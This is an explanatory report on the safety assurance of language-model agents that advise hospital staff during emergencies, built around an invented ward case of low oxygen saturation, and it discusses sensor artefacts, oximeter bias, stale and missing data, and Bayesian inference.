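# Safety and assurance of AI agents that advise staff in hospital emergencies

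## The agent, the emergency and the meaning of safety assurance

An AI agent for hospital emergencies is software that advises staff when a patient is in danger. Its large language model reads patient data, calls other programs as tools and chooses its next step towards that goal. The agent recommends a course of action, which may be to call a team, run a test, treat or move the patient, or wait. A nurse or doctor then decides whether to follow the advice. Safety assurance uses argument and evidence to find out whether a hospital has good reason to rely on that advice.

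An emergency here is a situation in which a delay of minutes can change whether a patient dies or suffers lasting harm. Most such situations arise on wards, in resuscitation and in emergency departments. On a ward, a patient who seemed stable deteriorates, often between observations and with nobody at the bedside. During resuscitation, a team is already in the room but fully occupied. In the emergency department, staff do not know the patients, and *Clinical Applications, Opportunities, and Implementation Challenges of AI in Emergency Medicine* (Ashiq, Munir and Yousaf, 2026) lists incomplete histories, nonspecific symptoms, language barriers and intoxication among the reasons diagnosis there is so uncertain. A fire or a sudden surge of casualties is also an emergency, but it raises questions about the building, the beds and the staff more than about any one patient.

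### The ward case

The following case and its numbers are invented for illustration. An agent must advise staff about a medical patient who has been immobile for four days. The monitor shows an oxygen saturation of 81% with a poor pulse waveform, and a heart rate of 128. The last blood pressure reading is 40 minutes old, and there are no blood tests from today. Location data from staff badges place a nurse "near" the bed.

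If the 81% oxygen saturation is right, the patient is in serious trouble, since healthy people are mostly at 95% or above. Days without moving make clots in the leg veins more likely, and a clot that travels to the lungs (a pulmonary embolism) would explain both the saturation and the heart rate, as might pneumonia. But a poor waveform means the finger probe is picking up a weak or disturbed signal, and a cold hand or a slipped clip can produce a false 81%. The heart rate would then need another explanation, such as pain or fever. A current blood pressure would help to distinguish these explanations, but the available reading is stale and may no longer be accurate. "Near" could mean at the bedside or behind a wall with another patient.

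The data are therefore partial, and the agent has to infer the rest. An environmental inference is a conclusion about something that no sensor directly reports, such as the patient's condition, the equipment, the room or the whereabouts of staff. Errors in either direction can do harm. Calling the emergency team for a slipped clip takes doctors and nurses away from other patients, while waiting too long to respond to a real embolism may kill the patient.

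### From alarm to agent

A fixed alarm compares one reading with a threshold, so it would sound the same whether the patient's oxygen saturation had fallen to 81% or the sensor clip had slipped.

A risk score combines many variables into a single estimate. Duke University's health system has run one for adult deterioration since May 2025. According to DIHI, its innovation institute, the software pulls new data every 20 minutes and predicts the risk of deterioration over the next 12 hours. In such a system, the ward patient's score might well rise at the next refresh, but the nurse would still have to work out what had changed and what to do.

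A chatbot can discuss what to do only after somebody asks, so it won't help if nobody at the bedside has noticed the 81%. The Southern Philippines Medical Center, a government hospital running at an estimated 133% of capacity, has adopted such a tool. SunStar's *SPMC makes history as first Mindanao gov’t hospital to adopt clinical AI* reports that clinicians type a question and receive an answer drawn from reviewed medical content, with links to the sources.

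An agent keeps going round a loop. Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, defines it by that loop and warns against giving the name to any system that merely contains a language model or talks fluently. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, writes the loop out formally. An agent is a set of five parts (π, M, T, V, E): a policy π, which is the language model; a memory M; tools T; verifiers V, which check proposals; and an environment E. At each turn *t* the following happens:

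1. The agent collects an observation *o* from the environment.
2. It retrieves whatever in its memory bears on that observation, *m*.
3. The language model proposes an action *a*, given *o* and *m*.
4. The verifiers check the proposal against the rules and the permitted format.
5. A tool carries out the action, which changes the environment and the memory for turn *t* + 1.

In the ward case, the agent's first observation is an oxygen saturation of 81% with a poor waveform. It retrieves from memory that the patient has spent four days in bed. The model proposes fetching the latest blood pressure, the verifier confirms that this is a read-only request about the right patient, and the tool returns a value time-stamped 40 minutes earlier. Over the next turns the agent looks for blood tests, finds none, and checks the badge system to see who is nearby. It gives advice only after these steps. It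 might advise the nurse to go to the bed now, look at the patient, reseat the probe and take a blood pressure. The nurse's actions produce new readings, which the agent uses as its next observations.

As Ahn explains, the language model emits a structured request for each action, and a surrounding program, the harness, runs the request and returns the result to the model. The harness therefore determines what information the agent receives and what actions it can take, and it keeps the log. Using tools can also make the answers much more accurate. In a study of clinical calculations that Ahn reviews, agents built on LLaMA gave wrong answers 88% of the time without purpose-built calculators and 16% of the time with them. With GPT as the underlying model, the calculators lowered the error rate from 64% to 4.8%.

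The loop can carry an early mistake forward, because the agent stores it in memory and reasons from it on the next turn. An agent that has attributed the 81% reading to a bad probe may then interpret everything else on that assumption. Every turn also takes time, and a delay of a minute and a half matters far more in a cardiac arrest than in a clinic. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared ways of diagnosing 546 emergency admissions across 12 diseases. Language-model agents reached 86.1% to 91.7% accuracy but took more than 90 seconds. The team's own system, Decision2Care, which assigns a probability to every option at each step, reached 86.5% in a median of 2.2 seconds.

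### Levels of autonomy

Two agents with the same language model can be allowed to do very different things. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical systems into four levels by the actions available to them. The right-hand column applies this scale to the ward case.

| Level | What the system may do | In the ward case |
|---|---|---|
| L0, inform | Explain in general terms, with no advice about a patient | Explain what a low oxygen saturation means |
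| L1, transform and aggregate | Extract, structure and summarise records | List the last day's readings with their times |
| L2, decision support | Recommend, but take no action | Advise the nurse to check the patient now |
| L3, supervised agent | Plan, use tools and queue actions for a person's approval | Draft an order for blood tests and hold it for a doctor's signature |

An agent that only advises fits this scale awkwardly. It plans and calls tools like an L3 system, but its output to staff is L2. This matters for testing because Ye and colleagues hold that each level inherits the unsolved problems of the levels below it. The ward agent can go wrong by misreading a record (L1), reasoning badly about a good record (L2), or sending a query to the wrong tool (L3).

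Xu grades actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they can do, so reading a record needs less checking than changing it. This grading is harder to apply to advice in an emergency. A recommendation changes nothing by itself, but a nurse may act on it within seconds, and an injection cannot be undone.

### What hospitals run in late 2026

Early-warning scores are the most established of these tools, and some have good evidence behind them. One, CONCERN, estimates risk every hour from patterns in what nurses write down and shows it as green, yellow or red. CU Anschutz's *Nurses power AI model to improve care of hospitalized patients* reports a randomised study of nearly 60,000 patients in two US health systems, with a 35.6% decrease in mortality risk and an 11.2% drop in length of stay. These figures come from the university's own news page, and any benefit came through the people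 who responded to the score. Other scores have done worse. Ashiq and colleagues point to the Epic Sepsis Model, which performed well below expectations when outside researchers checked it.

Triage tools help staff decide who gets seen first. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026) summarises an evaluation by Taylor and colleagues in which nurses with an AI tool identified patients needing critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster. Stroke software does a little more. Financial Express' *Making every minute count* reports that at the Indian hospital group Medanta, it analyses the brain scans within minutes, flags a suspected blockage and alerts three specialists, who can prepare before the patient has left the scanner. However, the software always follows the same steps from scan to alert, and the doctors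 decide on the treatment.

Hospitals have used language models mainly to read and write records, which is L1 work or close to it. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes an assistant inside the record system of a European university hospital, where 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations in five months, mostly to find information or to draft and summarise text. Sentara, a US system of 12 hospitals, has a summariser with citations that open the underlying chart entry. TechTarget's *How Sentara adapted clinical AI for case management* notes that the most popular prompt is for changes in the last 24 hours. KCUR's *Doctors are embracing AI in Kansas City hospitals* reports that at Saint Luke's in Kansas City, a second AI agent checks the first agent's summary before a person signs it off.

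A few systems come closer to giving emergency advice. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* describes a pilot in a tertiary emergency department, where integration was safe but clinicians used the system less over the four weeks. Another project added a language model to COMPOSER, an algorithm that predicts sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) four to six hours before it shows. The developers' account, *COMPOSER-LLM*, includes a trial in "silent mode", in which the software ran on live notes. A later conference abstract, *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), claims better acceptance among emergency clinicians with no delay to antibiotics. COMPOSER predicts only sepsis, so it would not help anyone decide whether the ward patient's probe had slipped.

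The most far-reaching claims come from China. Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Tencent’s Medical AI Models Break Into Critical Care* describes the LAN-AI Agent, launched in July 2025 for emergencies, surgery and intensive care. The agent builds a digital copy of the patient from vital signs, laboratory results, scans and device data, and suggests diagnoses and treatments. Yicai Global reports pilots in several leading hospitals. The device maker Mindray has a critical-care model called Qiyuan. Mindray's *CCTV's Focus Interview Spotlights Qiyuan Critical Care Model* reports its use in an intensive care unit in Zhejiang, and *Mindray unveils revolutionary AI model for health care* (Zhang, 2024) says it answers questions about disease, generates suggestions, writes records and looks up knowledge. Doctors at Shanghai's East Hospital, including the head of its emergency and critical care department, developed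 Med-Go, a model that more than 30 major hospitals elsewhere have also adopted. China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026) says that some clinicians hesitated because a response could take 20 to 40 seconds, and that the doctor has the final say in any disagreement.

None of these reports clearly shows a language-model agent in routine use that monitors a patient's data unprompted and advises staff during an emergency, and no such system had come to light elsewhere by the end of 2026. This is only weak evidence that none is in use, because hospitals often announce pilots in local news or not at all. The LAN-AI Agent may already fit the description on some wards.

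Most of the published research also stops before agents are used at the bedside. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) tested an agent that sorts vital signs sent in by patients under remote monitoring, and found it more sensitive to deterioration than individual clinicians. But the test used past data, so prospective trials are still needed to show whether such an agent speeds up treatment or improves outcomes. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an agent platform running on a Japanese university hospital's closed network. Connecting it to patient records is the next step. There is even less evidence from ambulance services. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes the integration of AI there as limited.

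### Claimed and actual autonomy

Most of these systems do less than the word "agent" suggests. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, reports interviews with 20 people in the United States, including developers, physicians and researchers, conducted between August and December 2025. The interviewees disagreed about what "agentic" means. Developers associated it with planning, memory and tool use, while people closer to the clinic used it to mean automating a workflow with fixed steps. They agreed far more about autonomy. One doctoral researcher described current systems as "0% autonomous", with a physician always in the loop, and another interviewee knew of none that would make a clinical judgment by itself.

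They said that agents worked for documentation, billing, scheduling and decision support that a clinician approves. One described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators that cuts the clinician's time from fifteen minutes to five, with the clinician still reviewing the settings. They said that autonomous diagnosis, complex multi-step clinical reasoning and real-time intervention in acute settings were out of reach. One reason, according to a professor of medicine, is that a moderate error rate may be tolerable in primary care, where a follow-up visit can correct an error, but not in an emergency room, where decisions are often irreversible.

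Aránguiz Dias and colleagues conclude that fully autonomous systems "do not exist in clinical healthcare settings", but their twenty interviews show only that the participants, most with technical backgrounds and all in one country, knew of hardly any such systems in 2025. The sample included few frontline clinicians with little exposure to AI, and the researchers did not observe any wards. They also say that autonomy in deployment is decreasing, which a single round of interviews cannot show. Not every vendor oversells its agents. In *The promise of AI agents in acute care*, Philips promotes them for repetitive, low-risk work such as annotating heart tracings.

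The point about testing still holds. If a hospital will only ever use an agent under a clinician's supervision, a score for unaided diagnosis measures something the hospital will never let the agent do. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues want evaluations of the system as staff will use it, including the oversight. In the ward case, that means studying the agent and the nurse together. Even an agent with no autonomy can influence care, because a tired nurse at the end of a shift may well follow the agent's suggestion.

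### Hazard, harm, risk, assurance and safety case

Safety engineers use a handful of ordinary words in fixed senses.

**Harm** is death or injury to a patient, such as brain damage from lack of oxygen or bleeding from a drug the patient did not need. A **hazard** is a state of the system that can lead to harm. In the ward case, one hazard is that the agent blames the reading on a faulty probe when the patient is short of oxygen. The patient has not yet been harmed at this point, and the nurse can still prevent harm by looking at the patient and noticing blue lips.

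**Risk** combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that in 1,000 alarms of this kind the agent wrongly advises waiting 10 times, nurses catch 8 of those errors, and one of the two remaining patients dies. The risk of death is then 1 in 1,000 alarms. If the ward is short of staff and nurses catch only 4 errors, and half of the uncaught errors are still fatal, the risk rises to 3 in 1,000 with the same software. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of risk. Decision2Care was wrong in roughly 74 of its 546 admissions, but Bao and colleagues count only four in which it was both confident and wrong. This difference matters because a visible sign of uncertainty gives the clinician a reason to check the advice.

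**Assurance** is justified confidence, based on argument and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Some risk remains even in an acceptably safe system, so somebody must say how much is tolerable. The confidence applies only to the stated use, so good results in summarising records do not count towards assurance of advice on a patient with an oxygen saturation of 81%.

A **safety case** sets out that argument and its evidence in a structured form, for a given use in a given place. For the ward agent, the claim might be that its advice does not delay the emergency call for a patient who is truly short of oxygen. The hospital would have to support this claim with tests on poor waveforms and out-of-date blood pressure readings, records of how quickly its nurses respond at night, and an account of what happens when the badge system shows a nurse near the bed but nobody is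 there.

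## What the sensors report and what they miss

The ward agent gets all its information from devices and records. Each source covers a few facts about the patient, and the sources update at different intervals and fail in different ways.

### The inputs

A bedside monitor continuously tracks heart rate and rhythm through electrodes on the chest, and oxygen saturation through a pulse oximeter clipped to the finger. The oximeter shines red and infrared light through the fingertip. Blood with and without oxygen absorbs the two colours differently, so the device can calculate saturation from the ratio of the amounts absorbed. Poor circulation, skin temperature and nail polish can all affect the result, according to *Pulse Oximeters*, a page from the FDA, the US medical device regulator. Blood pressure usually comes from an inflating cuff, so the figure on the screen dates from the last inflation,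 which in the ward case was 40 minutes earlier.

Wearable sensors extend monitoring to patients who are not wired to a monitor. The BioButton, a coin-sized device that sticks to the chest, records heart rate, breathing rate and skin temperature once a minute, but not oxygen saturation or blood pressure. *A Retrospective Observational Study of Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* (2024), some of whose authors work for the manufacturer, BioIntelliSense, describes its use during 11,977 hospital stays in Texas and Oklahoma. The device reported heart and breathing rates only while the patient was at rest, and until May 2023 it reported no heart rate above 125, so the ward patient's 128 would have been missing. Alerts for a high or low rate used the median of each hour's readings, so about half of the readings in an hour had to be abnormal to trigger one. A nurse at a central station reviewed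 the alerts, but only on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m.

On general wards, nurses usually check vital signs every four to eight hours. Breathing rate is the sign they miss most often and record least accurately, partly because some count breaths for 30 seconds and double the result. The time on an entry can also be misleading, since a busy nurse may take a reading at 14:00 and type it in at 15:30. Late charting can also affect the output of other software. Becker's Hospital Review's *Why nurses are protesting AI* reports that a nurse at the Californian health system Kaiser Permanente complained about a program that sets staffing levels from charted work. She said the next shift could be short-staffed if nurses chart late.

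Laboratory tests measure things that ward sensors can't, such as signs of infection or damage to the heart. But they happen only when somebody orders them, and a result reflects the blood when the sample was taken, which may be hours before the result reaches the record. Samples can also spoil. If red cells burst in the tube, for example, the potassium result is falsely high.

Some hospitals now have cameras and microphones in patient rooms. KFF Health News' *Forget Ringing the Button for the Nurse* reports that Houston Methodist Hospital has put them in every patient room so that nurses elsewhere can talk to patients. An agent could in principle use the same pictures to tell whether the patient is awake or anybody is at the bedside, but not through a drawn curtain or in the dark. Location tags on badges and equipment give a position, often only to the nearest room or zone. A badge may be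 on a jacket left over a chair, and a tag can show where a defibrillator is but not whether its battery is charged. Researchers have studied the errors of oximeters and monitor alarms far more than those of cameras and badges, so a hospital that wants its agent to use cameras and badges would have to measure their errors itself.

### Artefacts and false alarms

An artefact is a reading that comes from the measuring process and not from the patient. A slipped clip, as in the ward case, is a common cause. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* counted 6,571 monitor alarms, of which 71.5% concerned the equipment. There were 1,430 alarms for "probe off" and 437 for low oxygen saturation. The monitor had already detected and labelled the fault in the "probe off" alarms, so these counts alone can't establish that a slipped clip is the more likely explanation for the ward patient's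 reading. A clip hanging half off the finger is harder to detect because it can still produce a number, such as 81%.

A false alarm signals something that is not happening. A non-actionable alarm may be true but needs no response, and *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* gives the example of a passing dip in oxygen saturation. Under the international standard for medical alarms, an alarm is actionable if staff are expected to intervene within a set time to prevent or counteract deterioration. Fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms are actionable, according to studies cited in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*.

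Rates vary widely between studies. *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* logged 600,452 monitor alarms in 31 days, about one per bed every 88 seconds, and staff acted on 5% of them. Observers in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* recorded 1,216 alarms over 200 hours in intensive care and judged 66.3% false. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* summarises an older study in a children's intensive care unit, which found that 68% of 2,176 alarms were false and only 5.5% led to a change in treatment.

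These percentages do not all measure the same thing. The 5% counts alarms that staff acted on, and they may have ignored others that deserved a response. The false alarm rate also depends on how nurses attach the sensors and set the limits. In the 200-hour study, the share of false alarms fell from 79.5% to 48.9% after the nurses attended workshops on alarm management. Intensive care patients are attached to more equipment than ward patients, so none of these rates can be applied directly to a ward.

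False alarms take up staff time even when nobody believes them. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to check every one, which takes them away from patients known to be at high risk. This is one nurse's estimate, and Kaiser says it tests its monitoring tools rigorously. Staff who hear too many useless alarms may also develop alarm fatigue, responding late or not at all. An agent that responded to every monitor alarm with a paragraph of advice would make alarm fatigue worse.

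### Bias in pulse oximeters

A bias pushes readings in the same direction each time, so repeating the measurement does not remove it. Pulse oximeters tend to overestimate oxygen in patients with darker skin. Blood samples from patients receiving oxygen at the University of Michigan Hospital in 2020 showed that when the oximeter read 92 to 96%, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. In intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. Doctors call a shortage of oxygen that the oximeter does not reveal occult hypoxaemia.

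Later studies found the same pattern elsewhere. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* found occult hypoxaemia in 9.6% of measurements in Black children and 5.8% in White children. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* is closer to the ward case because it covers general wards in US veterans' hospitals, and it too found more occult hypoxaemia in Black patients. It also found that a recent blood test that agreed with the oximeter was a less reliable sign that later readings would be accurate in Black patients than in White ones.

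All these studies used race as a stand-in for skin colour. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer in 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units. Readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with darker skin. This small difference matters because staff act on thresholds and many patients are close to one. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, the five oximeters tested read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements on darker skin, depending on the model, against 1.2% to 26.9% on lighter skin. However, these were cheap fingertip models that the English health service had issued for home use, and the team did not test the hospitals' bedside monitors.

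Studies disagree about whether skin tone affects the accuracy of oximeters. In *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a systematic review, nine of 18 prospective clinical studies reported no inaccuracy related to skin tone. The largest of the nine had 400 participants but only one with dark skin, so it could hardly have detected the effect. The consequences for patients are less certain than the bias. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* found the evidence on them insufficient for firm conclusions, although patients with occult hypoxaemia fairly consistently did worse. The FDA proposed new recommendations for testing oximeters in January 2025 but had not finalised them by mid-2026.

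For the ward patient, this bias matters most after the nurse has reseated the probe. If the new reading is 93%, it is weaker evidence of a safe oxygen level in a patient with dark skin, and it isn't enough to conclude that the clip had only slipped. A blood sample from an artery would show whether the patient's oxygen is low.

### Delay and the age of a reading

When measurements are taken at intervals, a change can go undetected until the next measurement. One patient in the BioButton study had a heart rate above 120 about five hours before a bedside check first recorded it. The cause was atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm.

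A simple formula shows how quickly a reading goes stale. Suppose the patient's state changes at random at an average rate *r*. In a very short time d*t* the chance of a change is *r* d*t*, so the chance of no change is 1 − *r* d*t*. Multiplying together the chances for all the short steps that make up a time *t* gives exp(−*rt*) for no change at all. The chance that the state has changed at least once is therefore

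1 − exp(−*rt*).

With one change every two hours, *r* is 0.5 per hour. For the 40-minute-old blood pressure, *t* is two-thirds of an hour and *rt* is one-third, so the chance that the reading is out of date is about 28%. The rates in this table are invented for illustration.

| Age of the reading | One change every 2 hours | One change every 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4% | 15% |
| 20 minutes | 15% | 49% |
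| 40 minutes | 28% | 74% |
| 4 hours | 86% | over 99% |

The result depends heavily on *r*, which nobody knows for a particular patient. A hospital could estimate *r* from the records of similar patients, but the formula assumes that *r* stays constant, and it does not in a patient who is getting worse. A new heart rate of 128 is a sign that the ward patient's condition has begun to change faster, so the right-hand column may be more accurate for that patient. The formula also counts every change equally, even those too small to affect treatment.

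The agent needs to know when somebody took each reading. *KIRETT* (Nadeem, Zenkert and colleagues, 2025) describes a wrist-worn device for ambulance crews that displays vital signs beside the treatment steps that depend on them. In the German rescue manual it is based on, 29 of 37 treatment paths need at least one such value. The device shows a time next to each value, and "unknown" where a value is missing. This is a sensible design, but the time shown is when the software fetched the value from its database, so a blood pressure that a medic measured 40 minutes ago would look fresh if the software had only just fetched it.

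### Missing data and the wrong patient

The ward patient has no blood test results from today. Staff order tests when they are worried, so the missing results may mean that nobody was worried. They may also mean that nobody had time to check on the patient, or that the sample is still in the laboratory. Statisticians call such gaps informative because the chance that a value is missing depends on the patient's condition or care.

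In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients are deteriorating. On a well-staffed day, doctors order a blood test for 80 of those 100 and for 180 of the other 900. Of the 740 untested patients, 20 (2.7%) are deteriorating. On a short-staffed night, doctors test only 20 of the 100 and 90 of the 900. Now 80 of the 890 untested patients (9%) are deteriorating, which is close to the 10% rate among all patients. A model trained on well-staffed days would treat a missing test as a sign of lower risk, even on short-staffed nights, when it indicates almost nothing about risk.

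The agent can also change what missing data means. If doctors come to rely on it to suggest blood tests, a missing test will mean that the agent did not suggest one, and the agent would then treat its own failure to suggest a test as evidence that the patient is well.

Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that doctors and nurses notice things that never reach the record, such as how patients answer questions and how they walk. Wearables also leave gaps. The BioButton reports heart rate only at rest, so a run of missing values could mean that a patient is up and moving around or is restless and struggling for breath.

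Data can also be complete, current and accurate but belong to another patient. Suppose a nurse moves the ward patient from bed 12 to bed 14 and nobody updates the monitor at bed 12. The monitor then records the next patient's clean waveform and 97% saturation under the first patient's name. An automatic plausibility check might detect the sudden jump from 81%, but the reading would jump in the same way if somebody had put the first patient's clip back properly.

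### The BioButton at UC Davis

UC Davis Health in California began working with BioIntelliSense on remote monitoring in 2022 (UC Davis Health, 2022). In November 2023 they announced a programme to spot deterioration in bone marrow transplant and cancer inpatients before they became critically ill. It provides up to 1,440 sets of readings per patient per day.

Melissa Beebe, a nurse there for 17 years and a union representative, told Scientific American that the alerts flagged a change in vital signs without specifics, and that she often followed them up and found nothing. She had asked for a formal discussion before the rollout and felt that managers saw nurses who asked questions as resistant to technology. Managers said the device could help detect bleeding in the brain, a particular risk on her unit. Beebe objected that changes in heart rate, temperature and breathing come late in this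 kind of stroke. Earlier signs include slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking the patient, none of which the BioButton measures.

She also complained publicly in April 2024 about false alarms from a monitoring tool. Becker's Hospital Review does not name the tool, but the hospital's spokesperson said it had been in place since May 2022, the month of the first BioButton announcement. The spokesperson called her complaint "fear-mongering" and said the technology would make nurses' jobs easier. Blum (2024), in *California nurses protest ‘untested’ AI as it proliferates in health care*, commented that the nurses' protest was unsurprising if the hospital treated them this way.

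Beebe says UC Davis Health stopped using the device after about a year because nurses were recognising the sickest patients much faster than it did. The hospital says it piloted the BioButton alongside its existing monitors and chose not to adopt it because the alerts offered no clear advantage. The accounts are compatible, though the hospital does not mention the nurses' speed and neither account includes figures.

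The study from Texas and Oklahoma helps explain how a device can produce many alerts and still add little. In the 24 hours before a deterioration, the BioButton produced at least one alert in 73% of cases at the first hospital and 66% at the second. But it also produced alerts on 34% and 28% of patient-days without a deterioration, so roughly a third of deteriorations would have had an alert beforehand by chance. For every deterioration with an earlier alert, there were about 60 patient-days with a false alert at the first hospital and almost 100 at the second. Still, staff at the first hospital recorded 114 cases in which an alert led to a new diagnosis or a changed order. Most deteriorations without an alert involved low oxygen or low blood pressure, which the BioButton does not measure and which are the main worries in the ward case.

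Houston Methodist has kept the device and uses it for all patients outside intensive care. Its managers told KFF Health News that patients do better because staff catch problems earlier. One technician was watching 446 patients on the morning the reporter visited. Nurses can now take routine vital signs every eight hours instead of every four. Heart and breathing rates stay current, but blood pressure and oxygen saturation readings may be up to eight hours old unless another device measures them.

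## How the agent infers the situation from partial data

The ward agent has to work out whether the patient is short of oxygen or the sensor clip has slipped, and no single reading is enough to tell. Probability theory offers a standard way to combine the readings, and we can use it to judge how well a language model interprets them.

### Updating a probability with each observation

An ideal agent would list the possible states, give each one a probability, and update the probabilities with every new observation. Bayes' rule specifies the update. If R means that the low oxygen is real, S means that the probe slipped, and E is the new evidence, then

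P(R | E) = P(R) P(E | R) ÷ [P(R) P(E | R) + P(S) P(E | S)].

The vertical bar means "given", so P(E | R) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the low oxygen is real.

All the probabilities for the ward case are invented. The chance that the low oxygen is real starts at 20%. The chance of a heart rate above 120 is 60% if the low oxygen is real and 10% if the probe slipped. The chance of a poor waveform is 40% if the low oxygen is real and 80% if the probe slipped. The rule is easier to follow with counts, so the table starts from 1,000 alarms like this one.

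| Alarms | Low oxygen is real | Probe slipped | Chance that it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| With a heart rate above 120 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| With a poor waveform as well | 48 | 64 | 43% |

The fast heart rate raises the chance from 20% to 60%, and the poor waveform lowers it to 43%. If the agent had looked at the waveform first, the chance would have dropped to 11% and then risen to the same 43%. The order of the evidence doesn't affect the result, so an agent that followed the rule could not give too much weight to a clue because it came first.

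The calculation assumes that the two clues are independent once the state is known, so that among patients who are short of oxygen, those with a fast heart rate are no more likely than the others to have a poor waveform. This is doubtful because a large embolism can speed up the heart and reduce blood flow to the fingers, which weakens the signal. If the probability of a poor waveform were 0.7 in patients with both low oxygen and a fast heart rate, the final chance would be 57% instead of 43%.

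Two states are also too few. The clip may have slipped on a patient who is also short of oxygen, and a real shortage could come from an embolism or pneumonia, which need different treatments. To cover these cases, a hospital would need many more probabilities, which it could estimate only from alarms that someone had checked at the bedside.

The same method shows which observation the agent should ask for next. If a nurse reseats the probe and gets a clean waveform, a low reading would have a probability of 0.9 if the shortage is real and 0.02 if the clip had slipped. A low reading would therefore raise the chance of a real shortage from 43% to 97%, and a normal one would cut it to 7%. A new blood pressure reading would change the estimate less. If blood pressure is low in half of patients with a real shortage and in 10% of the others, a low result would raise the chance to 79% and a normal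 one would lower it to 29%. The agent should therefore ask the nurse to reseat the probe, which takes only seconds.

### From readings to words

A language model does none of this by default. The harness turns the readings into text, for example "SpO2 81%, poor signal, HR 128", and the model extends the text one short piece at a time. The model's probabilities describe which piece of text is likely to come next. If it writes "probably a probe fault", the probability of the word "probably" is not the chance that the probe has slipped. The model is not guaranteed to keep an internal list of possible states, or to revise its view by the amount Bayes' rule requires.

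A model can still estimate a probability when asked, and the estimate may be accurate. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared such estimates with those of 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The five cases covered common topics in primary care. For each, participants estimated the chance of a disease before a test and again after the result, and an expert panel had worked out reference values from the literature. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, came slightly closer to these values than the older GPT-4, and the clinicians' estimates varied far more than either model's. But these diseases and tests were well studied, whereas no literature gives the chance that a clip has slipped on a particular ward at night.

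An agent could also use a calculator for the arithmetic. The result would then be correct for the probabilities entered, but the model would usually have to supply them itself.

### Common errors of inference

A system that continues text is prone to filling gaps with plausible but unsupported facts. Most hospital notes that mention blood pressure give a value or call it stable, so an agent might write "blood pressure stable" about a patient whose pressure nobody has taken for 40 minutes. Ashiq and colleagues list plausible but incorrect explanations and the omission of important negatives among the risks of language models in emergency care. In the ward case, one such negative is the lack of blood tests from today. Aldo Faisal, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, warns in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that a wrong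 answer becomes more dangerous the more fluently a model expresses it.

Treating an old value as current is harder to spot because the value is in the record. Suppose the ward patient's last blood pressure reading was normal. A normal reading taken now would lower the chance of a real oxygen shortage from 43% to 29%, as above. But if there is a 74% chance that the patient's state has changed in those 40 minutes, the old reading may well date from before the trouble began, when it would probably have been normal anyway, so it lowers the chance only to 40%. An agent that ignores the time stamp would put the chance at 29%, which is much too low.

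An agent may also explain the data it has without requesting the observation that would show whether its explanation is correct. Models can often choose the right test when asked. Brodeur and colleagues asked o1-preview for the next test in 136 difficult published cases, and two physicians judged its plan correct in 87.5% of them, helpful in 11% and unhelpful in 1.5%. An agent on a ward, however, has to decide without being prompted to stop explaining the 81% reading and ask somebody to look at the clip.

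Two more errors, anchoring on the first explanation and sounding equally sure throughout, have been the subject of more direct experiments.

### How judgement shifts with a new fact

Medical schools use script-concordance tests to examine reasoning under uncertainty. The student reads a short case and a hypothesis, receives a new fact, and rates how the fact affects the hypothesis (*Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*). The score depends on how closely the student's ratings match an expert panel's (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008, *Script Concordance Tests*).

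Each rating is a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, P(E | R) ÷ P(E | S). In the ward case, the fast heart rate has a ratio of 6 and strongly supports a real shortage of oxygen. The poor waveform has a ratio of 0.5 and counts somewhat against it. An irrelevant fact, such as a tonsil operation in childhood, has a ratio of 1 and should change nothing.

McCoy and colleagues (2025) gave language models a test of this kind. PC Med Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports that the 750 questions came from 10 international datasets in several specialties. The researchers compared 10 leading models with medical students, residents (doctors in specialist training) and senior physicians. According to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, the best model scored 67.8%. Overall, the models did about as well as first- or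 second-year medical students and worse than senior residents and experts.

The Gateway also reports that the models treated irrelevant details as important roughly 90% of the time. Small errors like these add up in a long patient record. Suppose the ward patient's notes contain three irrelevant details and the agent gives each a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 1. The chance of a real shortage would rise from 43% to 72% without any new evidence. If the agent read the same details as reassuring, the chance would fall by a similar amount.

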